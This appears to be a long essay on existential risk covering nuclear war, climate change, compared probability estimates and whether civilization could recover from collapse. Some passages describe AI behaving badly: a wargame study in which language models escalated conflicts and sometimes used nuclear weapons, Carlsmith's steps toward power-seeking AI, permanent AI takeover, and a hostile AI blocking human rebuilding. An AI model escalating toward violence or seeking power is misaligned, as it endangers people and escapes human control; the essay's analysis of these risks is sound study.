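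The US and Russian governments agreed in February that they needed new talks soon. In late September they still had no treaty, and the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping reportedly reaffirmed at a summit in Shenzhen that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one, but their statement does not limit any weapons. The report of the summit comes from *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

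The end of the treaty could affect how destructive a war would be, as well as how likely one is. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that each country has about 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. If both used half of those 1,700, the total would be close to the National Academies' largest scenario. If both deployed all their warheads and then used half, the total would be close to Xia's. Deploying them all would take years, but no agreement now forbids it.

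### How hot it could get

The planet is about 1.4°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and between 2.3°C and 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges. In each scenario, warming has a two-in-three chance of staying below the projected level, so these figures are not worst cases.

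One reason for the uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, put it at 3°C in 2021, with a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. Each doubling adds roughly the same amount, so

eventual warming ≈ sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

where 280 parts per million is the concentration before industry. At 700 parts per million, compared with about 425 today, this gives 4°C for the central sensitivity and 6.6°C for the high one. Emissions and sensitivity would both have to turn out badly for warming to reach the second figure.

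Feedbacks could add to the warming. Thawing permafrost releases carbon, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. In the most extreme proposed feedback, the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans break up. In one simulation, this happened at about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide and added another 8°C. At the recent growth rate of roughly three parts per million a year, the atmosphere would take about 250 years to reach that level.

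In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp, who also co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, and his colleagues argued that researchers have neglected such outcomes. They pointed out that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention in IPCC reports than its likelihood warrants. They proposed research on how climate change could cause mass deaths through famine, extreme weather, war and disease, and on how one failure could set off others. They argued that sensible planning includes studying the bad cases, because the average outcome may account for only a small part of the expected harm.

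Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that climate research already relies heavily on a scenario with implausibly high emissions. Both sides have a point, because scientists have simulated the weather of a world 4°C or 5°C warmer many times but know much less about whether governments, trade and food supplies would keep functioning in it.

Extinction from warming alone still looks very unlikely. People cannot cool themselves by sweating once heat and humidity together pass a certain limit. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that some regions would begin to cross it at about 7°C of warming, and most of today's inhabited land at 11°C or 12°C. Later experiments found that the human body fails at lower temperatures than they had assumed, so dangerous heat would arrive with less warming. But Ord notes in *The Precipice* that even 20°C of warming would leave many coasts and highlands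 below the limit Sherwood and Huber used. Far less warming could still kill enormous numbers of people.

### Dangers that make other dangers worse

If neither nuclear war nor warming is likely to kill everyone directly, the main reason to include them among existential risks is that they are risk factors for other catastrophes. Kemp's team argues that warming could help start wars, spread disease and leave societies weaker when another disaster strikes. Nuclear war could destroy the institutions that restrain dangerous research, or push the survivors into a race to develop AI or biological weapons.

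A small increase in another risk can add up over time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year and climate stress raised it to 1.2%. Over 75 years, the total chance would rise from 53% to 60%. A risk factor can therefore matter even when nobody could point to the war it caused. But almost any social problem, including unemployment, could count as a risk factor in this sense, so the argument is convincing only where someone can describe how one danger leads to another.

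For climate and war, the Indus river is the clearest example:

1. Warming shrinks the Himalayan glaciers and makes the monsoon less reliable, so the river floods in some years and runs low in others.
2. Pakistan depends on the Indus for most of its irrigation. In dry years harvests fail and food prices rise.
3. Pakistan blames India, which lies upstream.
4. A terrorist attack or border clash starts a fight that neither government can easily abandon. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first.
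5. Cities burn, and the soot reduces harvests in countries that had nothing to do with the war.

Water has already been part of a crisis between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. In April 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, and the two countries fought for four days in May. However, the crisis was caused by terrorism rather than drought, and it ended without nuclear use. The treaty had also stayed in force through three earlier wars between the two countries.

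Research on smaller conflicts suggests that climate change has a modest effect on the risk of war. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts who had often disagreed. The experts agreed that climate had influenced armed conflict within countries, but thought that poverty, weak government and inequality mattered much more. On average, they estimated a 26% chance that 4°C of warming would substantially increase the risk of such conflict. Civil wars are a doubtful guide to nuclear war, though, because very few involve a nuclear state.

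AI could also raise the chance of nuclear war by making false alarms harder to recognize. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have used far more missiles. If AI combined the sensor data and presented only a conclusion, an officer would have less chance to notice a detail like the number of missiles.

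A very accurate warning system could still mislead. Suppose an attack has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and the system always detects an attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days. Only about one alarm in eleven would be real. An officer who had seen the system work perfectly for years might still believe a false alarm, especially with only minutes to decide.

AI might also help one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles. The second country would then worry about losing its ability to retaliate and might prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack. It would then have less time to check warnings and more reason to rely on AI. This could happen even if the AI could not find the submarines, as long as the second country believed it could.

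Leaders could also ask AI for advice. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a game is weak evidence about a real crisis, but the results are a reason to test newer models before any government relies on them.

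Better AI might also reduce the risk of nuclear war by catching false alarms that people miss and giving leaders more time to think. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it does much less about the routes to nuclear war described here, in which a person makes the final decision based on what AI has reported or recommended.

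### Evidence that the newer technologies lack

Governments have exploded more than 2,000 nuclear devices in tests, so engineers know how much heat and blast a weapon produces. Burned cities, wildfires and volcanic eruptions provide evidence about what happens after the explosions. When Tambora erupted in 1815, for example, crops later failed in New England and farmers sold livestock they could not feed. For climate change, scientists have more than a century of temperature records, air bubbles in ancient ice, and models whose old forecasts they can compare with what happened.

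The three newer technologies have no comparable record. Natural epidemics are only a partial guide to designer pathogens, and no physical law constrains predictions about advanced AI the way conservation of energy constrains a climate model. Freitas's calculations apply physics to nanotechnology, but nobody has built the machines they describe.

Even for nuclear war, physics can explain only part of how a catastrophe would unfold. It can predict how much a given amount of soot would cool a wheat field, but not whether the governments of countries with spare grain would export it to countries without any. Those decisions could change the death toll by hundreds of millions.

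## Estimates of probability compared

Estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or its prospects over the next century or so range from 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) to 10%. Nobody can check these figures against past cases, since humanity has never gone extinct. They all depend on somebody's judgment, and the people who gave them were often answering different questions.

### Who gave the figures

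For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom informally asked participants at that year's Oxford conference on catastrophic risks to estimate the chance that each of several dangers would kill a million people, kill a billion, or cause extinction before 2100. They reported the medians but not how many people replied, and told readers to treat the results with caution.

Ord's figures, from *The Precipice* (2020), are one person's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much.

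The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular risks or superforecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

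Most newer surveys concentrate on AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, and AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, puts their median estimate for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction at about 5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance of mass death, not extinction, separately for slow and rapid AI progress.

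The table shows medians, apart from Ord's row. A dash means that there is no separate figure.

| Who and when | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Molecular nanotechnology | Nuclear war | Climate change | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident | 1% | – | 19% |
| The same respondents | A billion deaths by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% from weapons, 1% from an accident | 10% | – | – |
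| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | – | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Above 0.01% | – | 0.55% | – | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | – | 0.074% | – | 1% |
| The same superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | – | 4% | – | 9% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad, in the long run | 5% | – | – | – | – | – |
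| Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | – | – | – | – | 15% if AI progress is rapid |

Nanotechnology appears only in the 2008 survey and climate change only in Ord's list, so anyone who ranks all five risks has to combine estimates from different sources.

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The ranking of risks can depend on which outcome is being estimated. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Dividing their median estimates for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear ones. The low nuclear figure fits the famine studies, in which many people still have food after even the largest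 war. The 2008 respondents gave AI the same 5% chance of killing a billion people as of killing everyone, so they seem to have expected any AI catastrophe of that size to end in extinction.

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe is broader still. It includes a permanent AI takeover that kills nobody, which would not count at all in the tournament. This difference must explain some of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, though it is hard to tell how much.

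The superforecasters' figures for extinction from AI, pathogens, nuclear war and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, but their separate answer for extinction from any cause was 1%. They may have expected half the risk to come from something else, or the gap may exist only because medians of separate questions don't have to add up.

The estimates may also reflect who took part. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe probably worry about it more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* raise similar doubts about the tournament. About 42% of its experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out.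 Only 14 biorisk experts answered the questions on pathogens before the tournament and seven afterwards, and *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* warns against treating them as a representative sample.

Estimates even depend on the format of the question. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the answers by a factor of a thousand.

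*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views. This suggests that the differences between the rows are not just misunderstandings.

### Combining the risks

Suppose that Ord's figures for AI (1 in 10), engineered pandemics (1 in 30), nuclear war (1 in 1,000) and climate change (1 in 1,000) are right, and that the four risks are independent. Humanity then avoids all of them with probability

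0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.868

and the chance of at least one existential catastrophe is about 13.2%. AI and pandemics alone account for 13.0%. Ord's own total of about 1 in 6 is higher because he adds other dangers, including 1 in 30 for man-made risks that nobody has foreseen.

The total depends heavily on the AI figure. Raising the nuclear figure tenfold, to 1 in 100, would bring the total to 14.0%, while raising the AI figure from 10% to 11% would bring it to 14.1%. The same calculation with the superforecasters' figures, excluding climate change, gives 0.46%.

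If each risk's own estimate stays fixed, the total probability changes little with how much the risks depend on one another. The total would be lowest, at 10%, if the other three catastrophes could happen only in futures where AI would have ended humanity's prospects anyway. It would be highest, at 13.5%, if no two of the four could happen in the same future, because the estimates would then add up.

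It makes much more difference to what people should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have an even chance of learning to cooperate well. If they do, the risk is 2% from AI and 0.67% from pandemics, and if they don't, it is 18% and 6%. The averages are still Ord's 10% and 3.3%, and the combined risk is 12.8%, almost the same as before. But the combined risk is 2.7% with cooperation and 22.9% without. Guaranteeing cooperation would therefore leave less risk than eliminating the risk from AI, which would still leave 3.3% from pandemics.

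Ord's low figure for nuclear war can mislead in a related way, because it excludes much of a war's effect on other risks. *Extinction risks and resilience* (Kattan, 2022) cites an estimate by the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative of a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year, or 39% over a century. If a war raised the later risk from AI and pandemics by three percentage points, again an invented number, nuclear war would contribute about 1.2 points of existential risk this way, twelve times Ord's figure. But his 10% for AI may already include those points, so adding them to the total could count them twice.

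If somebody used AI to design a pathogen, the deaths could be attributed to either AI or engineered pathogens. Forecasters on the 2026 panel disagreed about how to divide up such cases. Some argued that AI is now so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others thought the dangers that remain without AI were substantial.

### Models, judgment and tournaments

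Models can put a limit on the natural extinction rate or estimate the harvest lost to a given amount of soot, but no comparable model gives the probability that a president orders an attack or that survivors rebuild.

Researchers can instead break a risk into steps and estimate each one. Hadshar summarizes Carlsmith's calculation for AI by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically (65%).
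2. People have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, with very damaging results (65%).

He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, so the product is the chance of all four, about 14%. Further steps bring the chance of an existential catastrophe down to 5%. Separate estimates let readers see exactly where they disagree, which a single guess does not. However, small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied. Raising all four figures by ten percentage points would increase the product to 25%, and lowering them by ten points would reduce it to 6%.

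Expert surveys are quicker and draw on knowledge that is hard to put into a model, but people who study a danger may have chosen to do so because they already feared it. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention the availability heuristic, which makes easily imagined events seem likelier, and unpacking bias, in which someone who estimates the risks from nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately often gives a higher total than someone who estimates the risk from nanotechnology as a whole.

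To reduce such errors, the tournament's designers had participants make their own forecasts first, then work in teams and write out their reasons. The organizers could not wait for the answers to questions about the years after 2030, so on these they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among the five experts in their group's top fifth. These people may have better judgment in general, but superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

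Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if humanity is still here in 2100, nobody will know whether 3% or 0.4% was the better estimate. Survival is only about 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

Short-range forecasts can at least be scored, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. AI progressed faster than either superforecasters or experts expected. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

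By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change. The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results so far give no reason to trust either the optimists or the pessimists more.

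The underestimates of AI progress suggest that the superforecasters' risk figures are too low, but correcting for this would not bring their figures into line with the experts'. After the tournament, participants estimated the risk again, assuming that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what such AI would do. Skeptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and that AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down millions of people in remote places. Others replied that AI might need to succeed only once.

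### Disputes over the figures

Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, disputes Ord's claim that this century is unusually dangerous, and especially his figures for AI and pandemics. Fodor's estimate for AI is 0.0005%, the lowest in the range and one 20,000th of Ord's 10%. An estimate that low requires great confidence. Someone who gave Ord's figure a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise thought the risk was zero, would still arrive at 0.1%, 200 times Fodor's figure. This argument has limits, because it lets any confident pessimist raise everyone else's estimate. But it does mean that showing the arguments for a high risk are poor is not enough to establish that the risk is tiny.

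Other critics think Ord's figures for nuclear war and climate change are much too low. Kattan attributes this view to Sears but objects that Sears gives no specific reason, saying only that the figures "seem" too low. There is now some support for this view on nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction at 0.55%, more than five times Ord's figure, even though Ord was estimating a broader outcome. And if the chance of nuclear war is 39% over a century, Ord's 1 in 1,000 implies that only about one such war in 400 would destroy humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who doubts that civilization would recover so reliably should give a higher estimate. Ord kept his estimate low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could cause extinction, and no solid one of how it could permanently end civilization.

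The table has no second estimate for climate change to compare with Ord's. His reasons for lowering it in 2024 were that emissions were no longer following the worst of the standard scenarios and that the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. Neither resolves the concern of Kemp and his colleagues that researchers know too little about how societies would cope with severe but less extreme warming.

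Kattan names Torres, as well as Cremer and Kemp, among the critics who object to presenting such numbers at all, and agrees that readers tend to mistake a number for a measurement. The 2008 survey, for example, had a lot of influence for an informal poll at a conference. *Database of existential risk estimates* expects most readers to have seen it already, and reports a belief that it contributed to the compiler's own change of career.

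Kattan still prefers numbers with a warning attached, because "very unlikely" can mean one in ten to one reader and one in a million to another, and because critics can attack a definite figure more effectively. Ord also asks readers not to take his estimates as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". The evidence cannot support even that level of precision. His figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. Ord's broader outcome might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

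### Decisions that don't need an agreed number

When the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers between risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their extinction estimates differed eightfold. Superforecasters gave nuclear war the most only when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with the other risks.

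A government can also test a policy against the lowest credible estimate. The superforecasters, the least worried group in the table, gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people, by 2100. A program that cut this risk by one hundredth would prevent 64,000 deaths on average. If it cost $10 billion, that would be about $156,000 per life, whereas American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million. The program would therefore pass the test even without counting future generations. Its backers would still have to show that it could cut the risk by a hundredth, but evidence about the program itself can help with that.

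Ord favors better air filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light in shared buildings because they would also reduce colds and flu every year and would not help an attacker.

The direction of a risk is often easier to judge than its size. Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was due to expire, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. These are reasons to restore funding and negotiate new limits, whether the risk doubled from 1 in 1,000 or from 1 in 100.

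The size of the risk matters much more when a precaution requires large sacrifices. Banning advanced AI for several decades would mean losing huge medical and economic benefits. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% might think the ban is worth that loss, while someone who accepts 0.38% might not, even if they shared the same values.

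## When a catastrophe delays progress and when it ends it

A catastrophe delays progress if survivors rebuild. Progress is also delayed if civilization collapses and rebuilds several times before it becomes secure, or if people deliberately slow down to avoid a danger. Progress ends if humanity goes extinct, if civilization collapses and never recovers, or if civilization survives but stagnates permanently.

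People living through a long delay could not tell it from permanent stagnation. A farming society a thousand years after a nuclear war might be on its way to a second industrial revolution, or it might never have one. A society that stayed stagnant would eventually die out. Even if the risk of extinction were only one in a million per year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years and almost no chance of surviving ten million.

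### How many survivors it would take

Baum and colleagues report that estimates of the smallest isolated human population that would very probably survive for many generations range from 150 to 40,000. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have been the first to settle the Americas and Polynesia. But survivors would have to live close enough together to have children with one another, so a thousand people in bunkers scattered around the world might contribute little to humanity's survival.

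In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) examined three hypothetical catastrophes. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unchanged. She thought it very unlikely if a disaster such as a nuclear winter killed 90%, and fairly unlikely even if a war with nuclear and biological weapons killed 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people. She guessed that extinction would become more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

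Her main reason is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and humanity dies out only if every group does. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| How the survivors live | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez thinks 99% is much too pessimistic for the larger groups, since it would mean that almost nobody in a group of 100,000 worked out how to survive. The calculation also assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that it understates the danger if they are not. For example, a 5% chance of a disease that killed every group would make extinction at least 5% likely, however many groups there were.

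Survivors would also need skills that most people now lack. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died after being stranded in the Arctic, where the local Inuit had hunted for millennia. However, one to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers. Rodriguez expects leftover food and supplies would keep many of the others alive for one to ten years while they learned.

Some of Rodriguez's judgments rest on very little research. For example, she spent about an hour on whether 800,000 people could survive later droughts, storms and epidemics. She also considered only extinction within about a generation, leaving out a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation. Even so, 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else.

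### What past collapses show

The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, but the population recovered within about two hundred years. Hiroshima had working water pumps and some trains running within days of the atomic bomb, and regained its population within ten years. Both examples come from *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video by A Happier World that summarizes a chapter of philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome declined dramatically in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

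These cases are weaker evidence about a global disaster, because the rest of Japan could send food and workers to Hiroshima. No known disaster has killed more than a fifth of humanity. Historians also use "collapse" for something less drastic than losing industry. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, cites Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of a society's social and political complexity. The western Roman Empire collapsed in this sense, but its former subjects kept farming and working iron. *The people's history of collapse* points out that most written accounts of past collapses come from elites, who had the most to lose. Life for everyone else may therefore have changed less than these accounts imply.

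Florian Jehn (2024) describes an archaeological study that used radiocarbon dates as a rough guide to population over the past 30,000 years. Most population declines lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted 2,000. Societies that had suffered frequent declines tended to recover faster, which is discouraging for modern civilization because it has little experience of recovering from them.

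Jehn then estimated how long it would take to rebuild from hunting and gathering. He allowed about 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop a complex preindustrial society and 500 to industrialize. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. But this assumes favorable conditions at every stage. Modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years, so if farming takes only 2,000 years to establish, something must have prevented it for most of that time.

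Baum and colleagues suspect that climate explains why people began farming during the last 10,000 years, which have been warm and unusually stable, and not during two earlier warm periods. They still expect survivors to farm again, because the first generations would remember that farming works and would inherit crops far more productive than the ancient varieties. Jehn's doubts about a return to farming therefore apply mainly to cases where the survivors' descendants had forgotten farming altogether.

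### Whether industry could restart

Industry developed independently only once, in Britain, and then spread. Ancient China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced farming and large trading networks but never industrialized. The historian Robert Allen emphasizes Britain's expensive labor and cheap energy, which made it profitable to replace workers with machines. If he is right, survivors of a catastrophe would be at a serious disadvantage, because people have already burned the coal that was easiest to reach. Joel Mokyr emphasizes the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment. On his account, survivors who kept scientific books and habits would have a head start.

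In the video's summary of his chapter, MacAskill is optimistic about recovery. If 99% of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but with modern tools, buildings and libraries. They would probably keep their industry, and if they lost it, they could copy surviving machines. But they would find it extremely hard to industrialize again without easily accessible coal, which gives MacAskill another reason to want coal plants closed soon.

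Survivors could replace some of the resources that have already been used up. Rivers and wind are fairly easy to harness, and people smelted iron with charcoal long before they used coal, though making enough charcoal for a growing industry would require enormous areas of forest. Miners have taken the best metal ores, but much of that metal is now in cities and landfills, often as finished steel. Accessible phosphorus for fertilizer would be harder to replace.

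Knowledge might not stay usable for as long as metal does. According to *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, engineers have shown that they can store data for very long periods in quartz or DNA, but hardly anyone has studied how to make it understandable to people whose language and technology have changed. A library would be far more useful to the survivors' children than to their descendants a thousand years later.

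Baum and colleagues tentatively think that if the world lost industry, it would be about as likely as not to return. They expect any successor civilization to be smaller than today's, mainly because of depleted fossil fuels, but have little confidence in this. Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to preindustrial levels but is unsure whether they would get further.

MacAskill and Jehn disagree less than it appears, because MacAskill's survivors still have machines and people who can repair them, whereas Jehn's start again from nothing. The first few decades after a catastrophe would therefore matter most, and preparation could help. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe* (Maher and Baum, 2013) recommends working out which environmental and social pressures survivors would face, so that people can plan before a disaster.

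### Why the population might not grow back

Parfit's claim that a war killing 99% of people would be far less bad than extinction assumes that the survivors' descendants would eventually be numerous again. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked this assumption against three models of how people decide how many children to have:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Each survivor of a disaster has more land, so the population grows until it reaches the old limit.
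- In a model based on social norms, families aim for the number of children they consider ideal. A disaster need not change that number, so the population has no particular tendency to recover.
- In the Barro-Becker model, parents respond to wages and wealth. If a disaster destroys half of all people and half of all productive property, wages stay the same and so do family sizes, and the population remains half as large as it would have been. If the property survives, wages rise and time away from work becomes more costly. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the lasting fall in population can then be proportionally larger than the original one.

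Only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, add that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population even without a disaster, and that a small population could die out from a threat that a larger one would survive. Women need to have about 2.1 children on average to replace each generation. If they had 1.5, each generation would be 29% smaller than the last, and after ten generations, 80 million people would have fewer than three million descendants.

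*Irrecoverable collapse* argues that the possibility of a permanent collapse should change priorities. Nuclear wars and pandemics are much more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone. A collapse that permanently reduced the number of future lives by 99.9% would be almost as bad as extinction and is probably more likely.

This is a good objection to treating recovery as automatic, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because survivors who lost modern life would probably not keep modern family sizes. Farmers with plenty of empty land and little contraception would fit the Malthusian model better than the others. Low birth rates are a greater worry after a milder disaster that left modern society working, but that society would still have industry.

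Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on recovery, commented under the video that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent, though nobody can rule out either. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. The disaster would be much more than a setback if survivors rebuilt every factory and laboratory under a tyranny that nobody could remove.

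### What each danger would leave behind

Nuclear war would destroy cities, along with many of the libraries, machines and skilled people that survivors would need most. Rodriguez expects the resulting cold and other climate effects to last ten years at most, and thinks radiation would not threaten the species' survival. She worries more that survivors might all end up in one habitable region, such as part of Australia, where a single further disaster or war could kill them.

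A pathogen would leave buildings and libraries intact, so survivors would have far more to rebuild with. But they might avoid one another for fear of infection and remain in groups too small to last. Rodriguez doubts that they would stay apart for a whole generation, because people gain so much from cooperating. Recovery would be harder if the only survivors lived on small, remote islands and could not reach the mainland. Mirror bacteria might also hinder recovery by killing each new crop.

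Climate change gives people time to adapt, but its effects would last much longer than those of a war. According to models that Baum and colleagues cite, greenhouse gases will extend the present warm period by between 30,000 and 500,000 years. If another disaster destroyed industry, the survivors would have to cope with a hotter world without modern technology. Because emissions also postpone the next ice age, Baum and colleagues are unsure whether their overall effect is to make farming harder to restart.

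Recovery from a catastrophe caused by molecular nanotechnology would depend largely on whether the machines kept running. Free-living replicators could keep consuming whatever survivors planted. A war fought with nanofactory-made weapons would leave conditions more like those after other wars, and any surviving factories could speed up rebuilding. These factories would suit a small population very well if someone could supply them with chemicals and electricity.

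A hostile AI would be the hardest obstacle to recovery because it could outlast the catastrophe and deliberately prevent people from rebuilding. It could do this without finding every survivor if it controlled the best land and energy supplies. But AI depends on power stations and chip factories. If an AI destroyed these before it could repair them without people, it would stop working too, and the survivors would face the same obstacles as after any other collapse.

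### Repeated collapse

Suppose that an attempt to build a secure, lasting civilization succeeds with probability s, ends in extinction with probability q, or ends in a collapse with probability c, after which people try again. If these are the only outcomes and the odds never change, the chance P of eventual success is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of collapsing and succeeding later:

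P = s + c × P

Since s + q + c = 1, this gives

P = s ÷ (s + q)

With s = 0.6, q = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the probability of eventual success is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%. The chance of collapse affects only how long success takes. If s were 0.06, q were 0.01 and c were 0.93, the probability would still be about 86%, but people would need 14 attempts on average. At Jehn's 5,000 years per recovery, the collapses would add about 66,000 years.

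On these assumptions a collapse is purely a delay, because the survivors' chance of eventual success is the same as before. That changes if they might never rebuild. Let f be the probability that a collapse is permanent. Then P = s ÷ (1 − c × (1 − f)), and the original numbers give:

| Chance that a collapse is permanent (f) | Chance of eventual success now | Chance just after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
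| 0% | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 82% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% | 35% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% |

Baum and colleagues give even odds that industry would return after a collapse, which corresponds roughly to the third row. In that row, a collapse would halve the chance of success. It would therefore probably count as an existential catastrophe under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, which is based on lost expected value, even though people might still recover.

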